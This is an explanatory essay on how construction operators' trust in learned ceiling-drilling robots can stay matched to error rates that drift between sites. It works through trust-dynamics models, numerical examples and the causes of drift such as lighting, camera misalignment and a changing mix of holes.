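# Calibrating operators' trust in learned construction robots whose error rates change

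## What trust calibration means and the robots it is applied to

Trust calibration is the match between how far a person trusts a machine and what the machine can do. Researchers developed the idea for settings such as aviation, shipping and process control, where operators have sometimes relied on failing automation and sometimes refused to use automation that worked. The same problem now arises on building sites, where workers supervise robots that drill ceilings. Some of the newer robots learn part of their behaviour from data instead of having an engineer write rules for it, and their error rate can change from one building to the next.

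In an invented example, a ceiling-drilling robot drills 200 holes a shift. At site A, 1% of the holes are out of tolerance, meaning that they are further from their planned position than the job allows. At site B, 4% are. That is an average of two bad holes a shift at A and eight at B. When the robot moves from A to B, nobody tells the operator that its error rate has changed, and quite possibly nobody knows.

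The two error rates are hypothetical, but the pace is realistic. Clark (2025) reports in *Hilti Jaibot Pilot Summary* that one operator using a Jaibot, a commercial drilling robot, drilled 355 overhead holes in 12 working hours on a project in Austin, a rate of nearly 240 per eight-hour day.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be a machine or another person. *Toward a Framework for Trust Building between Humans and Robots* (Chang and Hasanzadeh, 2024) applies this definition to construction, where uncertainty is the possibility that the robot's behaviour will not fit the person's goal, and vulnerability is the loss the person may suffer as a result. The drilling operator faces both, because the next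 hole may be in the wrong place and somebody would then have to measure again and correct it.

Some earlier writers had treated trust as a willingness to take a risk, and a few as the risky position itself. Lee and See separate these ideas using a framework from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. For the drilling robot, the belief might be that nearly every hole so far has been good. The attitude, which Lee and See call trust, is the operator's confidence about the holes to come. The intention is a plan to let the robot work through the next bay alone. The behaviour is reliance, meaning whether the operator then lets the robot work unchecked, checks it, or takes over.

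The distinction matters because reliance depends on more than trust. Lee and See also mention workload and self-confidence, and the operator who trusts the automation and means to use it but has no time to switch it on. At site B, an operator may instead have serious doubts about the robot and still leave its holes unmeasured because the schedule has no room for measuring. A researcher who measured trust by counting checks would wrongly conclude that this operator trusted the robot completely.

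In a 1997 analysis of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley named two ways reliance can go wrong. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, which they say is commonly caused by false alarms. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned; the ship was off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

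Misuse in this sense need not involve carelessness. Lee and See describe it as people inadvertently violating critical assumptions and then relying on the automation inappropriately. The operator who carries on as before at site B fits that description well, because they assume B is like A and no one has told them it isn't. An operator at site A who goes back to drilling by hand after one bad morning would be an example of disuse.

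### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use several measures of how well trust fits capability, where capability means what the machine can do in the present task and conditions. Calibration is the correspondence between the two. Trust above capability is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. An operator who arrives at site B still expecting two bad holes a shift overtrusts the robot there, although the same expectation was well calibrated at A the week before. (Expected bad holes are a stand-in. Trust is an attitude, and few people feel it in percentages.)

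Resolution is how finely trust separates different levels of capability. An operator who expects two bad holes a shift at A and three at B has poor resolution, since the error rate has quadrupled and trust has barely changed. An operator with no resolution can still look well calibrated. Someone who expects five bad holes a shift everywhere would be wrong at each site but right on average after equal time at the two.

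Functional specificity is the degree to which an operator's trust differs from one function of the machine to another. *Implementation of a Robotic System for Overhead Drilling Operations* (Xu, Holgate and colleagues, 2021) reports on a Jaibot used on a Dubai tower in 2020. The robot notified the operator when it could not reach the programmed depth, but not when the building differed from the digital model it was drilling from. If the invented robot worked the same way, its operator would have reason to trust it more on depth than on position.

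Temporal specificity describes how closely trust follows changes in capability. Trust with high temporal specificity follows moment-to-moment fluctuations, while trust with low temporal specificity reflects only long-term shifts. Lee and See include changes of situation as well as the passage of time, so the move between sites counts. For the drilling robot, high temporal specificity would mean that trust falls on the first day at site B rather than a month later, when the pipe fitters start to complain.

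Lee and See also graph the relation, with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis. A diagonal line marks the points where the two match. Points above the line represent overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and points below it represent distrust, which may lead to disuse. Poor resolution appears as a wide range of capability that maps onto a narrow range of trust. Suppose the operator is on the diagonal at site A. Capability drops with the move to B, so the point shifts left into the region of overtrust. Its height stays the same because the operator has heard nothing that would change their trust.

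The graph is inexact because neither axis has units, so how far the point moves depends on how one scores capability. The robot's share of good holes falls only slightly, from 99% to 96%, but its number of bad holes quadruples. That count is probably the more useful measure for whoever has to repair the holes.

Some construction researchers use "trust calibration" to mean a process, whereas Lee and See use it to mean the match between trust and capability. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) defines it as workers' continuous adjustment of their trust to the performance they observe, and adds that calibration ensures that trust aligns with what the robot can do. But that adjustment produces a match only if the observations are a fair guide to the robot's performance. Lee and See's definition leaves open whether any process produces the match.

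### Learned robots, programmed robots and cobots

A programmed robot acts on rules and models written by engineers, while a learned robot gets at least some of its actions from a model trained on data. *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on an open-source library for robot learning, describes classical robotics as building separate modules for perception, planning and control from explicit models. Robot learning instead fits a single policy, which maps what the sensors register to what the robot does next, often from demonstrations that a person gave by operating a robot remotely. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), a survey, likens the classical approach to stopping at a red light and the learned one to riding a bicycle, a skill that comes from practice. It describes classical methods as predictable in well-defined settings and learned methods as more adaptable in complex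 or uncertain ones. Building sites are usually complex or uncertain, which is much of the reason for using learned robots on them.

In *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a doctoral dissertation at Brown University, Quartey (2026) writes that learned policies widen what a robot can do but "provide weak guarantees about what will happen and why". A planning system, as Quartey describes it, lists the conditions under which each action applies and the effects it should have, and a person can inspect that list. To pick up a book, for instance, the robot needs a free gripper and a book within reach.

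Many robots combine the two approaches. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics*, built a two-armed robot that drills and fastens brackets on a laboratory mock-up of a façade. In its shared-control mode, the operator wears a virtual-reality headset and brings the drill near the target. A trained image model then finds the mark or hole, and almost everything after that runs on fixed rules. The software accepts a detection only if its confidence score exceeds 0.85, then fits a plane to the wall, squares the drill to it and starts the hole. At any point in this mode, the operator can override the robot by squeezing a grip button, within the machine's limits on speed and force. The image model is the only learned component, but it determines where the robot drills, and Chen and colleagues warn that target-finding is sensitive to surfaces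 and conditions unlike those in the training data. *A Shared-Autonomy Construction Robotic System for Overhead Works* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for ceiling work with a remote operator and a neural method for planning and control around moving obstacles. The invented drilling robot is best pictured as this kind of mixture.

Programmed robots' error rates change too. The Jaibot follows digital plans while a worker operates it, according to its maker, Hilti. On the Dubai tower, 96 of 1,537 holes failed from all causes combined, and Xu and colleagues list a mismatch between the planned coordinates and the actual building among the sources of inaccuracy. A broken assumption is easier to find in a programmed robot than in a learned one, because a surveyor can check, for example, whether the building matches the model. Nobody has a complete list of the assumptions a learned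 component depends on. The nearest substitute is a description of the conditions in which its developers tested it, such as the particular lighting and concrete in Chen and colleagues' tests.

"Cobot", short for collaborative robot, commonly means a robot designed to share a workspace or a task with people, and it may be learned, programmed or mixed. ISO (2025) avoids the term "collaborative robot" in ISO 10218-2, its safety standard for industrial robot applications, reasoning that only an application can be collaborative. Jasmeet Singh, an Infosys executive quoted in the trade publication Manufacturing Dive, similarly says that a robot with a sharp tool is not truly collaborative until safeguards are in place. In ordinary usage, a drilling robot with a worker close by is still called a cobot. The worker may trust it to avoid causing injury and to put the holes in the right place, but confidence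 in its safety is poor evidence that it will drill accurately.

In Dubai, the operator used a tablet to drive the Jaibot to each workstation, steered it round obstacles and changed the drill bit when needed, while the robot drilled every hole it had identified from that position. Judging by the arm's working range, the ceiling was between 2.65 and 5 metres high. Clark counts it as a gain that the Austin crew needed no ladders or lifts, and it is clearly safer. But an operator on the floor doesn't see each hole up close, as a worker on a ladder with a hand drill does, and from that distance a hole that is a centimetre out can look much like a good one.

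### Drift and chance

Drift is a change in the error rate itself, whether it comes with a new task, a new site, a new software version or the passage of time. The learned model may stay the same, as at site B, where the surroundings changed instead. Chance variation is the scatter in the number of bad holes while the error rate stays constant.

When errors are rare, the number of bad holes per shift varies widely relative to its mean. If holes fail independently at a steady 1%, the number of bad holes in a 200-hole shift follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 200 × 0.01 = 2 and a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 1.4. Roughly 13% of shifts at site A would then contain no bad holes and about 5% would contain five or more, even though the robot's error rate had not changed. At site B, the mean is 8 and the standard deviation is about 2.8, and nearly one shift in ten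 would contain four or fewer bad holes.

So a count of five could be an unlucky shift at A or a fairly lucky one at B. An operator who loses trust in the robot over that count at A has reacted to noise, while one who dismisses it on the first day at B has missed a fourfold rise in the error rate. Well-calibrated trust would have to follow drift in the error rate and ignore chance variation, but the operator has only the counts to go on, and only if somebody has measured the holes. This raises the question of whether trust can match the robot's capability when the operator cannot readily see that capability change.

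## How the model says trust follows performance

In Lee and See's model, trust comes to match a machine's capability through a closed loop. Information about the machine shapes the operator's beliefs, beliefs shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the machine, and that intention leads to reliance. Reliance then produces new information, which updates the operator's beliefs.

Lee and See sort the information into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does and has done, which for the drilling robot means how many of its holes were in tolerance. Process is how the machine works and whether its methods suit the situation, such as whether the robot's image model can find the drilling marks in dusty light. Purpose is what the designers built the machine for. If they designed the robot for flat concrete ceilings, drilling into a ribbed one falls outside its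 purpose.

Operators can use one kind of information to infer another. Someone who has read that the robot is meant for flat concrete may expect good holes there before seeing any. Lee and See cite an experiment in which a written description gave operators high initial trust in this way. They also say that trust based on several kinds of information tends to be stable, while trust based on only one can be volatile. This is a problem for learned robots, because their process is hard to inspect and operators have to rely mostly on performance. By contrast, an operator who understood that a programmed robot put every hole 10 mm too far left could correct for it. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results hurt trust more than a large constant one.

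People rarely take in this information by calculating. Lee and See distinguish analytic reasoning, analogical judgement based on category or reputation, and feeling, which they give the largest role. The drilling operator might keep a tally of bad holes, trust the robot because a colleague on another site praised it, or lose trust in it after one hole hits a pipe. An equation for trust therefore summarises how trust ratings change and need not describe how people think.

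Lee and See single out self-confidence among the other influences on reliance. They report that operators with high self-confidence and low trust lean towards manual control, while those with low self-confidence and high trust lean towards automation. An experienced driller and a novice could therefore trust the robot equally but use it differently if one is more confident in their own drilling.

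### How use and trust affect what the operator sees

The loop can fail when operators don't rely on a machine, because they may then get no new evidence of how well it performs. Lee and See contrast machines that gather information with machines that act. An operator can judge a system that highlights possible targets on a screen without relying on it, by looking at the same scene, but can judge an automatic pump controller only while it is running the pump.

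The drilling robot presents the same problem as the pump controller. An operator who goes back to hand drilling after a bad morning at site A sees no more of the robot's holes, so distrust can outlast its cause by weeks. Lee and See suggest that this may be one reason why trust didn't fully recover in an early experiment after the automation had improved. Small differences in trust can also grow for the same reason. If two operators start with nearly the same opinion of the robot but only one tries it, that operator sees good holes and trusts it more, while the other doesn't learn that the holes are good.

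Too much trust can also leave operators with less evidence of how the robot performs, even while they keep using it, because they may monitor it less. Muir and Moray, in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996), found that operators of a simulated process plant monitored automation less when they trusted it more. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports similar experiments in which operators monitored untrusted automation more often. The Muir and Moray result needs some caution because a 2021 replication obtained different data patterns, and FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the attempt as failed in its atlas entry for *Trust in automation. Part II*.

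Lee and See warn that when operators rarely monitor automation, their trust may keep growing despite occasional faults. Anyone can measure the holes a robot has drilled in a ceiling long after it finishes, but an operator who trusts the robot has less reason to do so. An operator with moderate trust learns the most, because they let the robot drill and then check its work.

### A first-order equation for trust

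Evidence on how fast trust changes dates back to experiments by John Lee and Neville Moray in the early 1990s. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants ran a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial. Lee and Moray fitted an equation that predicted each rating from the previous rating, the plant's efficiency on the current and previous trials, and whether a fault had occurred on either. A fault reduced trust mostly at once, and its remaining effect faded over later trials.

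Lee and See call this a first-order process. In the simplest version, the speed at which trust changes is proportional to its distance from the level it is heading for. Gao and Lee later wrote trust as a weighted average of its old value and the operator's current belief about what the machine can do. Without the random noise in their equation, and with the belief taken to be accurate, that becomes

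T(next) = T + k(C − T)

Here T is trust and C is capability, measured on the same scale. The constant k, between 0 and 1, is the share of the gap between trust and capability that closes at each step. If k is 0, nothing the robot does affects trust, and if k is 1, trust jumps to the latest capability.

When capability is constant, the gap between trust and capability shrinks to (1 − k)^n of its original size after n steps. The time constant, τ, is the number of steps after which about 37% of the gap remains. It equals −1/ln(1 − k), or about 1/k when k is small. A low k means a long time constant and low temporal specificity.

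Lee and See write that the time-series equation accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' reliance. Lee's thesis gives the exact range as 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in the use of three automatic controllers. Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023), in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, give the equation, which predicts the percentage of automatic control from past use of automatic control, the difference between trust and self-confidence, and the individual's bias towards manual operation. Because trust ratings were an input and reliance was the outcome, the result doesn't test how closely trust follows capability. Some of the fit must also come from habit and personal bias. The result is decent evidence that trust and reliance go together, but it gives no value of k that could be applied to a drilling robot.

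### A robot that moves between two sites

Suppose k is 0.18 per shift, which gives a time constant of about five shifts. The number of bad holes the operator expects per shift can stand in for trust, with a lower number meaning higher trust. The operator arrives from site A expecting 2, but the true average at site B is 8. After one shift, the expectation rises by 0.18 × 6, to about 3.1. It reaches 5.8 after five shifts and 7.2 after ten. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes the operator learns site B's true average every shift.

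Now let the robot alternate between the sites, spending L shifts at each, and let D be the distance between the two levels of capability (here, six bad holes per shift). Call the gap between trust and capability just after a move g. By the end of the stay, it has shrunk to g × e^(−L/τ). The next move takes capability back by the full distance D, but trust had not quite arrived, so it has that much less ground to recover. The new gap is D − g × e^(−L/τ). After several moves the pattern settles down and each new gap equals the one before, which gives

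g = D/(1 + e^(−L/τ))

If each stay lasts one time constant, g is 0.73D, or about 4.4 bad holes. Stays of other lengths produce quite different patterns, for example in the operator's expectations at site B.

| Stay at each site | Bad holes expected per shift on arrival at B | Expected on leaving B | True average at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 shift | 4.7 | 5.3 | 8 |
| 5 shifts | 3.6 | 6.4 | 8 |
| 25 shifts | 2.0 | 8.0 | 8 |

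With stays of one shift, trust barely changes. The operator expects about five bad holes everywhere, so trust has almost no resolution. With stays of 25 shifts, trust is nearly correct most of the time, but the error on arrival is almost the full six holes. The longest stays therefore produce the best overall calibration but the largest error on the first day, which a manager who looked only at the average over several months could easily miss.

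Each step in the equation is a round of evidence, which may not be the same as a shift. If the operator measures holes only every fifth shift and k per round stays the same, the time constant rises from five shifts to 25. If operators check a robot less when they trust it more, trust will adjust most slowly when it is too high, an effect that a fixed k per shift leaves out.

In the model, trust also recovers as quickly as it falls. But Lee and See report that trust tends to reflect a machine's worst behaviour, and *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* describes sharp drops after failures in construction-style tasks. Lee and See use "hysteresis" for a delay that depends on the direction of change. If trust falls faster than it recovers, an operator who alternates between the sites will on average expect more than five bad holes a shift.

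### Trust as a count of successes and failures

A Bayesian account treats trust as an estimate that the operator updates after each success or failure. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, represent it with a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. Predicted trust is the mean of the distribution, α/(α + β). The starting values of α and β represent the operator's initial opinion of the robot. If every success and failure adds 1, predicted trust soon approaches the proportion of successes.

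Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who each supervised four simulated drones for 100 trials, with a threat detector that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. The model's average prediction error was 0.072 on a trust scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's model modified to use only the drones' performance history. Guo and Yang think their model did better partly because most people's trust changed a lot in early trials and then settled, which an equation with a fixed k cannot reproduce.

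Failures generally carried more weight than successes. Under Guo and Yang's formula for where trust ends up, this means trust would settle below the robot's success rate, however much of its work the operator saw. In one of their illustrations, a failure counts 2.5 times as much as a success. With those weights, trust in a robot that gets 96% of its holes right would settle at about 0.91.

Counting also makes a long good record hard to overturn. Suppose successes and failures count equally, the operator's starting opinion hardly matters, and somebody measures every hole. Twenty shifts at site A produce 4,000 holes, of which 40 are bad. The first shift at B adds 8 bad holes in 200. The total is now 48 in 4,200, so the operator's expectation rises only from 2 bad holes a shift to about 2.3. It takes 20 shifts at B to reach 5, half-way to the true figure of 8, and about 34 to close 63% of the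 gap, compared with five when k was fixed at 0.18.

Counting, which keeps a running average of the observations, follows the first-order equation with a k that shrinks as observations accumulate. Each new observation moves the average by 1/N of the gap between it and the observation, where N is the number of observations, including the new one. After 4,000 holes, the next one gets a weight of 1/4,001.

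That is the right weight if the error rate never changes, since an old hole is then as informative as a new one. Guo and Yang acknowledge as limitations that their model assumes the robot's ability is constant and the result of each task is available immediately. After a change, the old evidence is misleading. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* gives the example of a fictional stock whose average price jumps from $10 to $20, after which the earlier prices are a poor guide to tomorrow's. An operator using Bayesian reasoning could still adjust quickly by allowing for the possibility of a jump, and dropping the old counts after seeing signs of one or being told that the robot had moved.

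A simpler fix is to give old evidence less weight. *A Survey on Trust Modeling from a Bayesian Perspective* (2018) describes a reputation system that "forgets" old ratings so that recent ones matter more. If the drilling operator multiplied both counts by 0.82 before adding each shift's results, a hole from five shifts ago would carry about 37% of the weight of a new one. The total count would level off, and the estimate would then follow the first-order equation with k = 0.18.

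A higher k makes the estimate noisier, because it rests on fewer holes. The number of bad holes per shift at site A has a standard deviation of about 1.4, and with a fixed k the estimate has a standard deviation of 1.4 × √(k/(2 − k)). That is 0.4 bad holes when k is 0.18, and 0.8 when k is 0.5. A plain count over 20 shifts would be less noisy, at about 0.3. These figures assume that somebody measures all 200 holes, and measuring fewer would add noise.

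People seem to discount old evidence rather than give all evidence equal weight. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, compared models of both kinds using data from 240 students, who classified ships with help from an automated adviser and then judged how likely it was to be right next time. The adviser's reliability changed without warning in seven of the eight conditions. The models included plain Bayesian counting and the delta rule, a standard model of learning that replaces C in the first-order equation with the latest outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong).

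A pair of delta rules, one slow and one fast, fit best overall. The slow rule supplies the estimate unless the two differ by more than a threshold, in which case the fast rule does. In every condition, including the one in which reliability never changed, plain counting was the best model for at most 9% of the participants with a clear result.

This seems to conflict with Guo and Yang's result, but the studies differ in several ways. Guo and Yang let failures weigh more than successes, modelled ratings of trust instead of judgements of reliability, and compared their model with different alternatives. Neither model fits everybody. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, sorted 130 people into those who updated in a roughly Bayesian way, "disbelievers" whose trust stayed very low, and "oscillators" whose trust swung widely.

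Strickland and colleagues' learning rates would be hard to apply to drilling. Their slow rates averaged between 0.01 and 0.04 per observation, depending on the condition, and the adviser in their study was typically wrong once in every few classifications. For a robot that misses once in a hundred holes, a rate of 0.03 would mean that a single bad hole cut an operator's estimate of its success rate from 99% to about 96%, which is the whole difference between sites A and B. The estimate would swing between the two sites' success rates even if the robot stayed at one site.

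### Five assumptions to test

Trust matches a learned construction robot's capability in the way the model describes only if five assumptions hold at least roughly.

1. The robot has one capability for trust to match. The equation has a single C, but a drilling robot may be better at depth than at position. The model can cope with this if trust has high functional specificity. Lee and See report that a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Those operators knew where one controller ended and the next began, which is less obvious in a robot that learned its behaviour.

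2. The operator gets evidence of that capability. The equation puts C where Gao and Lee have the operator's belief about it, and Guo and Yang need a visible success or failure after every task. From the floor, a misplaced hole can pass for a success.

3. Capability changes more slowly than trust. Trust can be accurate for most of a stay only if the stay lasts several time constants. A robot that meets a new kind of ceiling every day would leave the operator near the average of them all.

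4. Experience carries over between tasks and sites. In the equation, trust on the first morning at B is whatever it was on the last evening at A. This helps the operator if the two sites are alike and misleads them if the error rate has quadrupled.

5. Trust guides reliance. Lee's thesis supports this, and so do Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, who found that people were more likely to let a delivery robot work autonomously when their trust in it was high. But Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants relied on a system that they trusted less than their own ability, and their own model, which they built with data from 340 people, agrees that the difference between trust and self-confidence doesn't explain every case.

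Drift makes several of these assumptions doubtful, but an error rate that changes between sites does not by itself refute the model. Temporal specificity already covers changes of context, and Lee and See list weather and poor maintenance among the things that can degrade a machine's performance. The model also allows for an operator who takes two weeks to adjust to site B, which is a case of low temporal specificity. The model would be seriously challenged if operators had clear evidence that the robot had got worse and their trust did not change. But almost any mismatch between trust and performance can look like missing evidence or a small k. To distinguish these from a failure of the model, a study would have to record what the operator saw as well as what the robot did.

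## Why a learned robot's error rate changes between tasks and sites

The trust equation takes the robot's capability, C, as given. On a building site, C depends on the conditions the robot meets, and its learned parts can respond to new conditions in unplanned ways. How much this matters in practice depends on how much of the robot is learned, which still seems to be rather little for most drilling robots.

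### Robots at work on building sites

Contractors' use of robots more than doubled in 2026, according to a BuiltWorlds report covered by the trade magazine Contractor (2026). *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* (Thibault, 2026) reports that small machines for repetitive tasks have had the most success, but that this is beginning to change. For example, Bedrock Robotics says its retrofit system for excavators now digs without an operator on projects for firms such as Sundt and Zachry (Obando, 2026, *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites*).

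The nearest real counterpart to the invented drilling robot is in Frankfurt, where two robots made by the German firm fischer are drilling about 16,000 holes in an office building's concrete ceilings. Kern and Wyatt (2026), in *Construction Robots Advance Frankfurt Office Build*, report that the robots follow a digital model of the building and automatically record drilling depth, time, coordinates and any strikes on the steel reinforcement. A contractor's employee says that accuracy is higher than before, but the article gives no measured error rate. According to fischer, its BauBot responds to any deviation from normal drilling with a "predefined strategy", and an operator always supervises it. If the Frankfurt robots work this way, their drilling is mostly programmed.

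DALE, a robot from the toolmaker DEWALT and August Robotics, drills the floors of data centres. Oitzman (2026) reports in *9 weeks to 9 days* that the robot takes hole positions from the building's plans and drills within about 3 mm of them. In its launch announcement, *Revolutionizing Construction* (2026), August Robotics claims 99.97% accuracy over more than 230,000 holes in 26 construction phases. If that is the share of holes within tolerance, only about 69 were bad. But this is the company's own figure, and an average could hide differences between phases. If the 69 bad holes were spread evenly, there would be fewer than three per phase. If they all fell in one phase of average size, that phase would have had an error rate of about 0.8%, close to the invented robot's rate at site A, and the other 25 would have had no errors.

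Learned components are easier to find in robots that move around and inspect things. Stanton (2026), in *McLaren Construction deploys autonomous robots on its sites*, reports that McLaren will use Spot, a four-legged robot, to photograph sites, compare the work with the digital model and make safety patrols. McLaren has already tested the robot on several sites. McLaren's Spot runs software from FieldAI that uses foundation models (large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks). Boston Dynamics' *Advancing autonomous robotics for safer, more efficient construction operations* (2026) argues that shifting terrain and changing layouts have long made sites difficult for traditionally programmed robots. The claim is plausible, but it comes from the company that sells Spot.

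Learned manipulation, in which a model controls an arm as it handles materials, is mostly still in the laboratory. For instance, *Generalizable Skill Learning for Construction Robots with Crowdsourced Natural Language Instructions* (Yu, Kamat and Menassa, 2025) tested its method in a drywall experiment with a full-size industrial arm. This leaves a gap in the evidence, because the drilling robots with long records on real sites appear to be largely programmed, while the robots with the most learned behaviour have records from laboratories and simulators.

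### What makes the error rate drift

A learned policy generalises from examples, and a new site can differ from those examples, which is called distribution shift. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han et al., 2026), a survey of large models for text, images and video, includes good performance under such shifts as part of reliability. A site can change how often the robot's sensors register a given input, or it can change which action is right for that input.

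Hard shadows from work lamps, dust over the drilling marks, and ducts that force the camera to look from the side all give the robot images unlike those it trained on. *Visual Spatial Attention and Proprioceptive Data-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a learned system for inserting anchor bolts into concrete. In tests on 12 unfamiliar holes under three kinds of lighting, two of which cast misleading shadows, the system succeeded more often than the alternatives tested.

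*Visual Sim-to-Real Learning for Robotic Insertion under Geometric Variations* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) illustrates in simulation how much a change in a scene's appearance can affect a robot's error rate. The policy controls an arm that pushes reinforcing bars, bent into rectangular loops, into a rack with 1.4 mm to spare. It learned in a simulator that kept changing the lighting, colours and textures, and it succeeded there in 96.1% of attempts. A second version, trained in a scene that always looked the same, succeeded in 91.1% of attempts while the appearance stayed fixed and 2.8% once it varied, although the mechanical task was the same.

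A new material can change what a familiar sensor reading means. *A Peg-in-hole Task Strategy for Holes in Concrete* (2024) explains that holes in concrete vary in finish and shape because the material is brittle, and that friction adds noise to the robot's force readings. Suppose a bolt-setting robot learned on smooth holes that a sharp rise in resistance means the bolt has reached the bottom. In rough concrete, the same rise may mean that the bolt has jammed halfway, so the robot stops too early. The reading looks normal, so a check for unfamiliar inputs would miss the problem.

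When Sun and colleagues moved their policy from the simulator to a real arm, in some failed attempts the arm kept rotating a stuck bar instead of backing it out. They attribute this to differences between simulated and real contact.

A new specification can have the same effect, for example if a painted cross that used to mark the centre of a hole now marks the edge of a panel. It can also change only the standard by which the work is judged. If the tolerance for holes tightens from 10 mm to 5 mm, the error rate will probably rise even though the robot drills exactly as before.

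A new task usually changes the robot's inputs and the actions it should take. Yu and colleagues write that skills learned in one domain do not transfer easily to another, and that people have to reprogram how the robot interprets the scene, plans its path and handles materials. An operator who knows that a robot drills 99% of holes correctly therefore still knows very little about how well it would hang drywall.

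A robot's error rate can also change because its hardware changes. If a camera tilts by one degree and isn't recalibrated, the robot will misjudge the position of a mark a metre away by about 17 mm. *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025) reports that the performance of current policies degrades significantly "even when the camera is bumped slightly". In the simulated tests of *RoboLab* (2026), success often required the camera on the robot's wrist to stay close to its intended position, while an external camera could move further without much harm. This matters for any drilling robot that carries its camera on the arm, close to the dust and vibration. A drill bit wears out over many shifts, which gives the operator time to adjust their trust, but a passing ladder can knock a camera out of position in a second.

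A software update can change a robot's error rate even when the site, task and hardware stay the same. Retraining a policy to fix a weakness can also change behaviour the developers wanted to keep, because the same network produces both. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave a policy extra training demonstrations, and its performance dropped in some of the conditions they tested, though they don't know why.

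### When the mix of work changes

The average error rate can also move when the robot handles every kind of hole exactly as well as before. Suppose it puts 1% of holes out of tolerance in plain concrete and 10% where there is dense steel reinforcement above the ceiling surface, because the bit hits a bar and wanders. If a share p of the holes is of the difficult kind, the average error rate is

(1 − p) × 1% + p × 10% = 1% + p × 9%

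Site A has no dense reinforcement, so the robot's error rate there is 1%. At site B, a third of the holes are difficult, and the error rate is 4%. Of the 200 holes drilled in a shift at site B, about 133 are in plain concrete, and on average 1.3 of those are bad, compared with 6.7 of the other 67.

The error rate can also change within one task. Suppose instead that site B has only plain concrete, but somebody knocked the camera during the move, and the robot now misplaces 4% of plain holes, up from 1%. The operator again gets eight bad holes a shift, but what they learned at site A about plain concrete is out of date. In the first case, what they learned is still true, and an operator who already expected 1% in plain concrete and 10% near dense steel would arrive at site B well calibrated, as long as they knew which holes were near dense steel.

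So the assumption that the robot has a single capability for trust to match can fail even when the robot doesn't change. When the error rate changes because the mix of holes does, each hole at site B has either a 1% or a 10% chance of being bad, so the 4% figure doesn't describe any one of them. An operator who is slow to adjust there may seem to have poor temporal specificity, when the problem is poor functional specificity, because they treat two kinds of hole as one.

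The operator cannot see the reinforcing steel from the floor, so they would need structural drawings, a scanner or a record of what the drill hit. The Frankfurt robots log reinforcement strikes, which could help. If strikes and bad holes rise together, a change in the mix of holes is a likely cause, whereas more bad holes without more strikes would suggest a problem with the robot or its sensors.

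A robot's average error rate can fall while the robot gets worse. Suppose worn parts double its error rate in plain concrete to 2%, but it moves from site B to a third site where only a tenth of the holes are difficult. Its average error rate falls from 4% to 2.8%.

An update can also lower the error rate at one site and raise it at another. If retraining cuts the error rate near dense steel from 10% to 7% but raises it in plain concrete from 1% to 1.5%, site B's overall rate falls from 4% to about 3.3%, while site A goes from two bad holes a shift to three. A developer who tested on ceilings like those at B could correctly report an improvement even though the operator at A sees more errors.

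### A simulated test of panel installation

Published error rates for learned construction robots are easy to overinterpret. *Sample-Efficient Robot Skill Learning for Construction Tasks* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of teaching a robot to install panels. One uses vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The other uses reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves through rewards, and in this study it also drew on human demonstrations.

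All tests ran in a physics simulator. In one scene, the robot moved a panel from a desk onto a stand. In the other, it lifted a panel from the ground and fitted it into a tilted frame. Each vision-language-action model made 50 attempts in scenes that matched its training, apart from slight shifts in the panel's position. The results for two related models, π0 and π0.5, were as follows.

| Scene | Model | Robot arm | Demonstrations from the scene | Pickup | Placing | Alignment |
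|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk | π0 | Franka Panda | 100 | 60% | 44% | 32% |
| Ground | π0.5 | UR5e | 200 | 100% | 96% | 80% |

A third model, OpenVLA, failed at every stage in both scenes. Hu and colleagues attribute this to its single camera view and coarse movement steps. The reinforcement-learning policy they chose for the final comparison picked up the panel every time, but the panel was always in the same place.

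The pickup rates of 60% and 100% do not establish a difference between sites, because the scene, the model, the arm and the number of demonstrations all changed together and the test cannot separate their effects. The robot did better in the ground scene, even though Hu and colleagues consider it the harder one.

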